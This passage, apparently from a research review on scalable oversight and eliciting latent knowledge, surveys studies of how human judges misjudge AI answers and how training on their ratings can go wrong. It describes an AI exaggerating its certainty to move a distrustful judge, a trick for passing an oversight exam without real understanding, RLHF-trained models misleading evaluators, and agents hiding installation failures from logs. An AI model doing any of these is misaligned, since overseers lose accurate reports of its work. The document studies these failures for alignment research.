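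*Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) uses the same rule, with the divergence in the same direction, to choose what a person sees. The assistant estimates the state of the world, predicts what the user would believe after each possible observation, and shows the observation that would leave the user's beliefs diverging least from its own. Twelve people tried it on four tasks. In one, they drove a simulated car whose video feed kept freezing, and the assistant replaced the stale picture with a prediction of the current one. In another, they tried to keep a spacecraft level as it landed. People tended to land at an angle, perhaps because they underestimated small tilts. The assistant learned from their play to correct for this by exaggerating the tilt on the indicator, and people then kept the craft more level.

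Reddy and colleagues could not measure what the players believed, so they do not know whether better beliefs caused the better landings. Practice may also explain part of the gain, because everyone played without the assistant first, although Reddy and colleagues do not think it explains a large part. They could measure beliefs in simulated users, who found their way around a house using remarks about nearby objects. The assistant raised the probability these users gave to their true position from about 18 to about 49 percent (geometric mean).

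Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, apply a closely related objective to text. They train a language model to write a paragraph on a topic, and a simulated reader then uses the paragraph to answer a related question. The reward is ln f(y), where f(y) is the probability the reader gives to the true answer y. If the true answers follow a distribution p, the expected reward is −H(p) − D(p || f). The entropy H(p) does not depend on the paragraph, so training for this reward means minimising the KL divergence D(p || f), which has the true distribution p in place of the model's beliefs.

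Band and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on trivia questions. It learned to write sentences such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", and readers' confidence then matched their accuracy much better than with a version trained only to be factually correct. Accuracy was as good or better, and the closer match held for human readers too. The method also made the model less precise. When the models wrote biographies, a task they had not been trained on, those trained to express confidence made more accurate claims. Band and colleagues attribute a surprising part of this gain to a larger share of statements that were less precise but still correct. Égré and Spector's speaker gains from saying "around 40" in a similar way. But computing the reward requires the correct answer, y, which is available for trivia questions. The vault's owner could train a system on questions he can check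 and hope that it stays candid about the rest, which was also the plan for training a reporter on easy cases.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, train a model to avoid leaving false beliefs in a listener. In one of their tasks, a seller describes a house to a buyer, and a language model estimates the buyer's beliefs about five features of it. Their measure, belief misalignment, adds up the absolute differences between these beliefs and the facts, and tracks how much the total grows over the conversation. It correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive the dialogues were, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. People apparently care about what the listener ends up believing as well as whether each sentence is true. A model trained to minimise misalignment scored 0.11 on this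 measure, against 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model. Its average score on the selling task was also lower (0.40 against 0.53), though Abdulhai and colleagues do not consider this a significant sacrifice.

An absolute difference would be a bad substitute for KL if the seller were unsure of the facts. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the roof is sound. Her expected misalignment is 0.18 if the buyer ends up 90 percent sure too, but only 0.10 if he ends up certain, so she does best by making him overconfident. This problem does not arise in these experiments, because the seller knows the facts, but it would arise for the diamond.

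### When exaggeration wins

A false statement can work in the same way as the false tilt indicator. Suppose the model is 90 percent sure that the diamond is gone, and the judge distrusts it. If it says "90 percent", he moves to only 60 percent. If it says "I am certain", he moves to 88 percent. The divergences are about 0.226 and 0.002, so the rule selects "I am certain", which is false because the model is not certain. In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, Armstrong asks whether an AI should allow for biases such as confirmation bias and optimism by giving people inaccurate information that leaves them with a more accurate impression. Under the rule, it should do so whenever the judge's predicted reaction favors the inaccurate answer.

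One defence of the exaggeration is that words mean what their hearers take them to mean, and this judge takes "certain" to mean about 88 percent. The defence would work in the situation Égré and Spector describe, where the listener knows how the speaker chooses her messages and the speaker chooses the best message for a listener who knows this. Between two such people, "certain" would mean 90 percent.

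The distrustful judge, by contrast, thinks the model is claiming certainty, and he discounts the claim because he suspects the model of overconfidence or worse. If he finds out that it exaggerates, he will discount its claims more heavily, and it will have no stronger word to use. The model will also have to say "certain" when it is 99 percent sure, so he can no longer distinguish that case from one in which it is 90 percent sure. Other people may also read the answer. A colleague who trusts the model would move to 90 percent on reading "90 percent", for a divergence of 0, but might move to 99.9 percent on reading "certain", for a divergence of 0.37.

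### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to apply the rule only to answers that are literally true. The model may then say "90 percent" but not "certain". The judge ends up less accurate, staying at 60 percent in the example. The model may be able to recover some of that accuracy by giving reasons. If it adds that the weight on the pedestal dropped to nothing at three o'clock, and the judge moves to 85 percent, the divergence falls to about 0.011. But the model is then choosing its reasons for their effect. It could omit a true fact that would have made the judge hesitate, and its answer would still be literally true.

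It is also unclear how the requirement of literal truth should treat plain statements made under uncertainty, such as "It is gone", which has a 10 percent chance of being false. A strict ban on such statements would leave the model with little to say except probabilities, and a looser one, like Evans and colleagues' rule against negligent falsehoods, needs a threshold for acceptable risk of error. Even so, combining the requirement with the rule of matching the judge's beliefs to the model's is better than using either alone. The requirement alone would allow Armstrong's misleading sentence about cancer, but the belief-matching rule would reject it, provided that human survival is among the states that count.

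Armstrong's condition about values addresses the danger that an answer might give the judge accurate beliefs about the robbery by terrifying him, so that from then on he cares only about security. The divergence doesn't measure this change because it compares only beliefs. A designer could minimise D + λV, where V measures how much the judge's values change and λ is the weight given to that change, but there is no accepted way to measure V. Critics of Armstrong's suggestion doubted that the brain contains anything like a function that assigns a number to each state of the world, and some doubted that people's values are stable at all. Armstrong expected beliefs and values to be hard to separate. He also thought the goal would need many other constraints, and he had in mind a boxed oracle answering a single question.

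A perfect measure of values would not solve the problem, because facts can properly change what people want. An owner who learns that his diamond was looted from a temple may decide to give it back. His values might have changed, or he might be applying the same values to a new fact. If V counts this as a change and λ is large, the model does best by not mentioning the temple.

### What the rule takes for granted

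P_model(w) is what the model has worked out, and obtaining it is the whole problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A developer who had it could show it to the judge directly. If the developer uses the output of a human simulator instead, the rule fails without any sign of trouble. For a judge who has seen a convincing video, that output might be (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and the rule would then select "it is there", with a divergence of 0. The developer could leave the calculation to the model, which has access to its own beliefs. But then the developer must make sure that the model performs this calculation and not some other, and cannot tell this from answers that are impossible for the developer to check. The rule therefore communicates latent knowledge but does not elicit it.

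The two distributions must also be over the same states, so comparing them requires a correspondence between the two world models.

The remaining requirement is to predict the judge's beliefs correctly. Reddy and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong prediction. Participants had to find their way across a small grid, and could tell where they were only from messages that named an object in front of them. Some objects were missing from the participants' maps. An assistant that assumed the maps were complete often named these objects, because each stood in only one place and would have made an ideal landmark, but these messages were useless to the participants. Another assistant worked out from the participants' movements that they were ignoring these objects. It named landmarks that were on the map, and people moved towards their goals faster.

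To learn what a user believes, Reddy and colleagues ask afterwards what the user was trying to do, then look for beliefs that would have made the user's actions sensible. A vault could collect similar evidence about its owner. An owner who hears "it is gone" and calls the police presumably believes it, but if he called only as a precaution, the method would wrongly infer that he did. The method also assumes that people keep forming beliefs in the same way once the assistant starts to alter what they see. Reddy and colleagues say that when people do adapt, it tends to help. That may be true in a landing game, but a judge who discovers that the system has been exaggerating is likely to adapt in a way that makes things worse.

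Searching over many answers makes prediction errors more serious. Like the SmartVault's search for plans, it can find answers whose predicted effect on the judge is excellent only because the prediction is wrong. Band and colleagues guard against this by penalising the trained model for moving too far from the model they started with. The penalty limits the damage from a faulty simulated reader, but also how much the model can learn when the simulated reader is good.

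### Testing the judge instead of simulating him

Armstrong proposed testing what a person has understood by asking them questions. In his first version, one AI has to convey some facts to another and can communicate with it only through a human. If the facts arrive intact, the human has presumably understood them. But people can pass on a message that means nothing to them, and the second AI would have an incentive to extract information from the human by any means available. Armstrong therefore removed the contact between the human and the second AI, so that the AI only writes a yes-or-no question and the human answers it alone.

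*True understanding comes from passing exams* turns this idea into an exam. The two AIs start with the same beliefs about a subject. The first AI then receives new evidence, updates its beliefs and explains the subject to the human. The examiners then draw one question at random from an enormous list of formally defined questions. The second AI, which has not seen the new evidence or interacted with the human, puts the question into words the human can understand. Both AIs earn a reward if the human answers correctly.

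Most of the details are meant to prevent cheating. The list is too long for anyone to memorise the answers. It includes the negation of every question, so the first AI gains nothing by telling the human always to answer no. Each question is close to 50-50 under the AIs' original beliefs, so the second AI cannot predict the answer or hint at it. The examination comes without warning, perhaps once in a thousand conversations, so the first AI has to explain things properly every time, but the human can usually use the explanation without being examined.

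The examination needs no model of the judge, because the judge answers the questions directly. When nobody can check those answers, they have to be marked against the first AI's updated beliefs. The examination is also cruder than the KL divergence, because a judge who is 51 percent sure of "yes" gets the same mark as one who is 99 percent sure. If the judge gave a probability instead, and the score were the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the first AI would score highest by minimising the KL divergence on each question, for the same reason as in Band and colleagues' training.

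A critic objected that the scheme depends on the choice of questions. A systematic method would cover everything in the AIs' original beliefs, and most of what the new evidence changes may be trivial to humans. In the vault example, a million questions might concern temperature and lighting and only a dozen the diamond, so the first AI would do best by lecturing on temperature. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem. One suggestion was to have a third AI write questions that are hard for the human but not impossible, though a very hard question can still be unimportant. The critic also doubted that two AIs could often share all their beliefs except for one known piece of evidence. Restoring a copy of the first AI from before it saw the evidence is easy, but that copy will also lack everything else the AI has learned since.

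Another commenter found a way for the human to pass without understanding the subject. The first AI compresses its advice into a short string and has the human memorise it using a memory palace, a technique of placing items in an imagined building. The second AI then turns an incomprehensible question about proteins into "Is the third object in the memory palace a warm colour?" The human answers correctly without learning anything about proteins. Armstrong replied that the trick is brittle because both AIs must know the exact sequence, and that it might be broken by making the AIs less certain about each other. He did not know whether memorised data would do better than something like real understanding when the examiners can choose from a billion questions. It probably depends on the subject. If a few hidden facts determine most of the answers, a few memorised objects are enough, and a theft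 from a vault may well be such a subject.

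## How human judgements of accuracy go wrong

Anyone designing a method that chooses answers by their effect on a judge needs to know how real judges respond to right and wrong answers. Researchers can measure this by asking people to rate answers already known to be right or wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then trains a language model to get high scores from it.

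Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The judges earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

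The question-answering model went through RLHF twice, once with a reward model built from ratings of similar arguments and once with one built from chatbot users' general preferences. Programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because a pilot study had shown that students mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
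|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column counts only items that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, and in the first, the judges were wrong more often than chance after training. They used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before, so they were not making less effort. Some of the later programs were wrong but passed every test the students devised.

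### What the first result still supports

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the original study's code gave the question-answering model only the opening of each story during training. It estimates that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

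They then reran the general-preferences case with full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened stories explain why the model learned so little, but perhaps not all of the original pattern. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often lack the full context too, but did not mention this in the paper.

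Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment. The judges did have the passages, so their error rates are still good evidence of how well-argued wrong answers mislead people who have three minutes to judge them. The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. It also provides little evidence about latent knowledge, because a model that never saw the relevant page had nothing to withhold. On the question-answering task, the judges failed to notice that the model lacked the information it needed. About 30 percent of the programming problems were also cut short, but nobody has rerun that part with the fault corrected.

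### Missing evidence, expertise and time

A judge may go wrong because the relevant evidence is hard to find. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured this with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Raters recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, could search the web while judging whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker did the same task separately. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, raters working alone were right 69.3 percent of the time. Another group, who saw the web pages and quotations the checker had found but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3 percent of the time. Since the first group could also look for evidence, this modest gain measures only the benefit of having the evidence found for them.

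The effect of expertise is harder to isolate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-option questions on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Before getting any help, they were right 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared the majority answer of several raters with that of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, the raters scored 44 percent and the model 68 percent. On Hidden Agenda, which tests whether people can detect deception, the raters scored 83 percent and the model 82 percent, a difference of one item in sixty. People evidently do better on tasks that need no specialist knowledge. But these scores come from people answering questions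 themselves rather than rating answers, and neither experiment compared specialists with laypeople on the same questions.

The effect of time is the least certain of the three. Wen and colleagues kept their time limits fixed, so their results do not show whether more time would have helped. In Jain and colleagues' first round, raters got through about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1 percent of the time. In a later round, raters averaged 13 sentences an hour across four experiments, and those working unassisted were right 82.7 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. Spending nearly twice as long on each sentence may also have helped, but the experiment does not show how much.

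### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Evidence and time may not help much if the judge has already accepted the machine's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine is correct and neglect information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Once a judge believes the machine, both biases lead the judge to give too little weight to evidence against its answer.

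Recchia and colleagues let 192 participants question a chatbot whose initial answers were right exactly 75 percent of the time. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question, and their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still below the chatbot's. In a second experiment, under much better conditions, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for GPT-4. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

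Some of this is a reasonable strategy rather than bias. Someone who knows no Lojban and hears that the system is usually right has good reason to agree with it, since always agreeing would have scored 75 percent in either experiment with little effort. But ratings produced that way don't identify which quarter of the answers is wrong, and a developer who trained on them would mostly be reinforcing the answers the system already gives.

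The same strategy may account for some more encouraging results. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer general-knowledge questions correctly. The successful participants may have answered the questions they could and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If so, their advantage over the model would shrink as models learned what people know.

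Showing people the AI's suggestions can make the problem worse without lowering their average accuracy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a chatbot was being deceptive. The most common answer among three raters was right on 62.5 percent of items when they had no help, and on 61.7 percent when they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each with a short rationale. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3 percent.

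That small change combines a gain and a larger loss. With Sonnet's suggestions, the groups' accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right, but fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on those it got wrong. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 percent of all items, so the share of items on which Sonnet was wrong and the groups were right, and could therefore have corrected it, fell from 12.7 percent (0.347 × 0.367) to about 7 percent (0.347 × 0.206). In one dataset, unaided groups recognised 89.7 percent of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2 percent for groups with Sonnet's suggestions. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so something other than the assistance may have contributed. A second form of assistance, using Gemini, showed nearly the same drop on the items Gemini got wrong, from 36.2 to 21.8 percent.

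Considering the other side is an old remedy for confirmation bias. Half of Recchia and colleagues' first group read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the chatbot, a simple procedure related to the debates that a later section covers. Their average shift towards the chatbot's answer was smaller. It would have taken someone from 50 percent to about 74 percent confidence, compared with 83 percent for those who did not read the arguments. They were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although this was an exploratory finding and their overall accuracy was not significantly better. These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of a judge's own prior opinions, because Recchia and colleagues chose subjects on which most people would have none.

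### Wording and persuasion

On a dataset about lying chatbots, Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of the three candidates was right. Among raters who picked one of the candidates, only 11 percent picked the right one, whereas random choice would have given 33 percent. Deference to Sonnet cannot explain all of their results, because raters saw the candidates in random order and did not know which one it preferred. Either Sonnet wrote better rationales for its preferred answers or people tend to make the same mistakes as the model.

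Fluent prose may lead judges to miss errors, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of other factors. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate several language models in three rounds. The researchers report that as the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-written errors pass. However, the tasks and the rating forms both changed between rounds, so the result does not show how much of the effect came from the writing.

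One study, by Jain and colleagues, measured the effect of stated confidence. Some raters saw the fact-checker's verdict and a confidence score, but none of its evidence. On sentences that the checker got wrong, these raters did worse than raters with no help (p = 0.042), even though the score for those sentences was never above about 62 percent. Raters who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse than raters with no help. Because the study compared so many groups, this is weak evidence that the score itself misled anyone.

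Persuasion experiments have much larger samples. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI systems moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, did and 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. In a separate test, an AI system raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

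The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, and the human debaters wrote 54. An AI system restricted to human length and speed did no better than coached debaters. Confident wording does not seem to explain the AI systems' advantage. They used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for this did not reduce their advantage.

These results do not measure how well people judge accuracy. Policy proposals have no known correct answers to check people's judgements against, and a system that argued only for true conclusions could score as highly as one that argued only for false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues have some evidence that true claims do not persuade people more than false ones, as they should if people judge accuracy well. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of a persuader's claims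 that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05).

Still, these participants had come to give their opinions. They weren't rewarded for spotting errors, and they gave one impression of the whole conversation instead of checking its claims. Checking would also have been slow. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and Jain and colleagues' raters, in the experiments on assistance, judged about 14 sentences an hour. At that rate, checking 37 claims would take more than two and a half hours. A judge with a time limit can check only a few, so a speaker can gain by saying more.

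The AI systems' effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. This does little to make ratings more reliable, because a developer collects them within minutes and may use them for training indefinitely.

### When judges do well

The most useful help in Jain and colleagues' experiments was showing raters only the search results and quotations, without the checker's reasoning or verdict. These raters did better than unaided raters on sentences the checker got right (79.3 against 71.3 percent) and no worse on those it got wrong (64.0 against 61.5 percent). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85 percent when the checker was right, but made raters significantly worse when it was wrong. Even a wrong verdict can come with good quotations, and a rater who sees only the quotations may draw the right conclusion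 from them.

Breaking a question into parts helps on some tasks. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide difficult questions into subtasks and give people the ones where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 on factual questions that required searching, but it did not change on any of the three deception datasets. They suspect that the subtasks there covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the speaker was deceiving anyone. They tested only 191 questions from eight datasets, so each gain depends on a small number of questions. The method also needs people to do some of the work themselves. When Shi and colleagues used a similar method with Gemini, the model had already filled in 96 percent of the subtasks on one dataset, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

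Some judges also find errors by questioning the system. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which participants got the right answer although the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of them, participants caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced together its answers to different questions, or did both. In 20, the chatbot switched to the right answer and argued for it. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a system that was consistently wrong or deceived people competently.

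People can also improve the combined result without being more accurate than the AI overall, provided they make different mistakes (complementarity). In Jain and colleagues' first round, the checker was right on 87.7 percent of sentences and the raters' majority verdict on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it scored 60.5 percent and the raters 71.3 percent. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest gave 89.3 percent, or 91.3 percent when the raters also had the quotations. After more practice, however, raters did as well without the quotations, and seeing the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

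Later attempts to combine people and models on other tasks have gained less. Shi and colleagues calculate that if someone could always pick the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the unaided raters had it, accuracy would be 78.0 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models, even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini. The model's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong, so it was little help in deciding when to ask a person. Jain and colleagues succeeded largely because their checker's confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong.

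This arrangement would not work at all with a human simulator. If the simulator predicted people's answers perfectly, it would be wrong exactly where they were wrong, so they would notice no errors to correct. In the vault example, if the owner were asked for a second opinion, they would look at the same camera feed and agree that the diamond was safe.

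## Correcting a judgement by modelling what the judge believed

A mistaken rating can still show what a judge wants if the developer knows what the judge thought had happened. Suppose the vault's owner watches a faked video of the diamond and gives it a high rating. He is wrong about the vault, but the rating reflects his wish to keep the diamond. If the developer knows what he believed, they may be able to work out what he values and apply those values to what really happened. Unlike the belief-matching rule, which predicts the beliefs an answer will cause, this method infers values from a rating the judge has already given.

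### Judges who see only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an AI agent that installs software on a user's computer. The agent has full information, but the judge sees only a log of the messages that its commands produce. The judge compares two logs at a time. In the paper's model, the judge forms a belief about what happened in each case, works out how good the result is on average under that belief, and usually prefers the log with the higher average. The probability of preferring the first log is

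1 / (1 + exp(−β(V₁ − V₂))),

where V₁ and V₂ are the two averages and β measures how consistently the judge picks the higher one.

Standard RLHF uses the same formula but treats V₁ and V₂ as the true values of what the agent did. With enough comparisons, it learns how good each course of events looks to the judge and trains the agent to maximise that.

In one example, the agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, which lets programs run on the card, with or without suppressing error messages. If the log contains nothing after the driver installation, the judge cannot tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. The table assumes that the judge thinks these are equally likely, and that hiding a failure makes the result one point worse.

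| What happens | What the log shows | True value | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA fails and the log records it | Drivers installed, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |
| The agent installs CUDA | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |

Suppose half of all attempts succeed. Attempting the installation with normal logging is worth 3.5 on average. Attempting it with errors suppressed is worth 3 but appears to be worth 4.5, so RLHF trains the agent to suppress errors. Even a fairly suspicious judge does not prevent this, because the agent benefits from hiding a failure as long as silence looks better to the judge than an error message. With these values, it does until the judge is more than five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure.

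Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define the overestimation error for a course of events as the amount by which the judge's estimate of its value exceeds its true value, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which the estimate falls below the true value, or zero if it does not. An agent's strategy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the best strategy and looks better to the judge. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the best strategy but is worth less.

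Overjustification is less obviously a fault, because it corrects a judge who underrates the agent's work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting with an adviser going over last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. It occurs in the CUDA example if only one attempt in ten succeeds and the judge is 90 percent sure that silence in the log means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the judge would suspect a hidden failure and value the result at −4.4. The judge correctly values an attempt with normal logging at −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail, only to show that it has not made one secretly.

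In another example, successfully installing NumPy, a Python library, produces no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the judge would rather not read. Suppose half of all attempts succeed and the detailed log takes one point off the score. If the judge thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that no message means the installation succeeded, RLHF trains the agent to skip the installation and still get credit for it. Below 30 percent, it trains the agent to produce the detailed log.

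When the same events always produce the same log, any strategy RLHF selects that looks better than the best strategy but is actually worse must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. A strategy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. This difference is larger for the selected strategy than for the best one, because the selected strategy looks better but is worth less. So either its overestimation error is higher, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which makes it a case of overjustification.

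A judge who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would avoid the problem, and would be right on average even without reading any logs. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and training makes it harder to achieve. A judge may correctly believe at first that one silent log in ten hides a failure, but that figure will be out of date once the agent has learned that hiding failures is rewarded.

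### Solving for the judge's values

Suppose that a judge sees either a clean log or a log with an error message (the figures are invented). After a clean log, the judge thinks success 90 percent likely and gives a rating of 0.8. After an error log, the judge thinks success 5 percent likely and gives −0.9. Let s be the value the judge places on success and f the value of failure. If each rating is the average of s and f, weighted by the judge's beliefs, then

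0.9s + 0.1f = 0.8

0.05s + 0.95f = −0.9.

The solution is s = 1 and f = −1. The clean log gets 0.8 instead of 1 because the judge has some doubt about it. A developer who knows that the agent failed and hid the failure behind a clean log can score the episode −1 instead of 0.8.

Comparisons reveal only differences between values, but these are enough to identify the best strategy, because adding the same amount to both values would not change which one is best. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.85(s − f) = 1.7, so success is worth 2 more than failure.

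The developer can solve for s and f because the two logs produce different beliefs. If both logs left the judge 90 percent sure of success, the judge would give both the same rating, say 0.8, and the developer would have one equation for two unknowns. The values s = 1 and f = −1 would fit it, but so would s = 0.7 and f = 1.7, which make failure better than success. More ratings of the same two logs would not help. If the judge held the same belief after both logs but rated them differently, the two equations would contradict each other, so the developer would know that something in the model of the judge was wrong.

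Lang and colleagues describe the remaining uncertainty in general terms. They put the judge's beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for each log and a column for each course of events, and the values of the courses of events in a vector G. The judge's choices depend only on BG, so adding a vector G′ to G changes none of them if BG′ = 0. G′ must also have the same form as G, in which the value of a course of events is a sum of rewards for the states the agent passes through. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. The judge's choices determine G, up to a constant, exactly when the ambiguity contains only the zero vector.

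In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the judge's choices determine only the average value of the two cases. If the judge thinks they are equally likely, 11 for each would fit, but so would 1 for success with normal logging and 21 for success with errors suppressed. A developer who inferred the second pair would train the agent to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the judge's beliefs. The NumPy example doesn't have this ambiguity, because other logs determine the value of skipping the installation, and the value of a silent success then follows from the judge's choices about silent logs.

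Lang and colleagues tested the correction on both examples with a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF found the best strategy in none of the four settings, and the corrected version found it in three. Both CUDA settings remained ambiguous after the correction. The corrected version failed in one, and they attribute its success in the other to luck. They also construct a case in which the correction can produce a worse strategy than standard RLHF even with a correct belief model, because some values that fit the judge's choices perfectly lead to that strategy.

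### A belief model in the judge's own terms

Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what judges expect about the features they care about, because real judges do not assign a probability to every possible sequence of events inside a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, develops a theory of this kind.

Their belief model starts with a list of features that matter to the judge, such as whether a program works and whether it is secure. For each episode ξ, meaning everything the agent did and what came of it, a vector λ(ξ) records how far each feature is really present. A second vector, e(ξ), records how far the judge believes it is present. With r as the vector of values the judge places on the features,

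true value of the episode = λ(ξ) · r

judge's evaluation of it = e(ξ) · r.

In the log example, the features are success and failure. A failure hidden behind a clean log has λ = (0, 1) and e = (0.9, 0.1), and r is (1, −1). The model also includes a set of admissible vectors r, so a developer can build in anything already known about the judge's values.

Two vectors r and r′ predict the same ratings if e(ξ) · (r − r′) is zero for every episode ξ. They also give every episode the same true value if λ(ξ) · (r − r′) is zero for every episode. A developer can therefore recover the true values, even without recovering r itself, if and only if every two admissible vectors that predict the same ratings also give the same true values.

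One of Lang and Forré's examples is a judge failing to detect a vulnerability in a program. If judges never suspect a vulnerability in any program, they could give the same ratings whether they dread vulnerabilities or want them, so the ratings contain no information about how bad they think vulnerabilities are. The developer then needs either more evidence, such as ratings of programs whose vulnerabilities people did notice, or an assumption that restricts r, such as that a vulnerability is equally bad wherever it occurs.

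A developer is unlikely to know exactly which features a judge uses. Lang and Forré therefore introduce belief models that "cover" the judge's true one. A covering model may use different features, and more of them, but the judge's feature values must be translatable into values for the new features that reproduce both the judge's evaluations and the episodes' true values. If the covering model also meets the recovery condition, any admissible values that fit the ratings will give every episode its correct value. This is because the translated values are one such fit, and the condition ensures that every other fit gives each episode the same value.

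Both requirements are hard to satisfy at once because extra features make it easier to cover the judge's model but also provide more ways to explain the ratings. Suppose the developer adds the feature "the log is clean" to the log example. The two ratings fit a judge who values success at 1 and failure at −1 and does not care about logs, but they fit equally well with a judge who cares only about logs and values a clean one at 0.8 and an error message at −0.9. Under the second interpretation, a failure hidden behind a clean log still scores 0.8, the same as before the correction.

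The developer could exclude the second interpretation by assuming that nobody cares about logs for their own sake. It would be better to find judges who saw the same clean log but had different beliefs about how likely success was. For example, a judge who had heard that this agent hides errors might think success only 40 percent likely. That judge would rate the clean log −0.2 if they care about outcomes, and 0.8 if they care only about the log.

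### When the belief model is wrong

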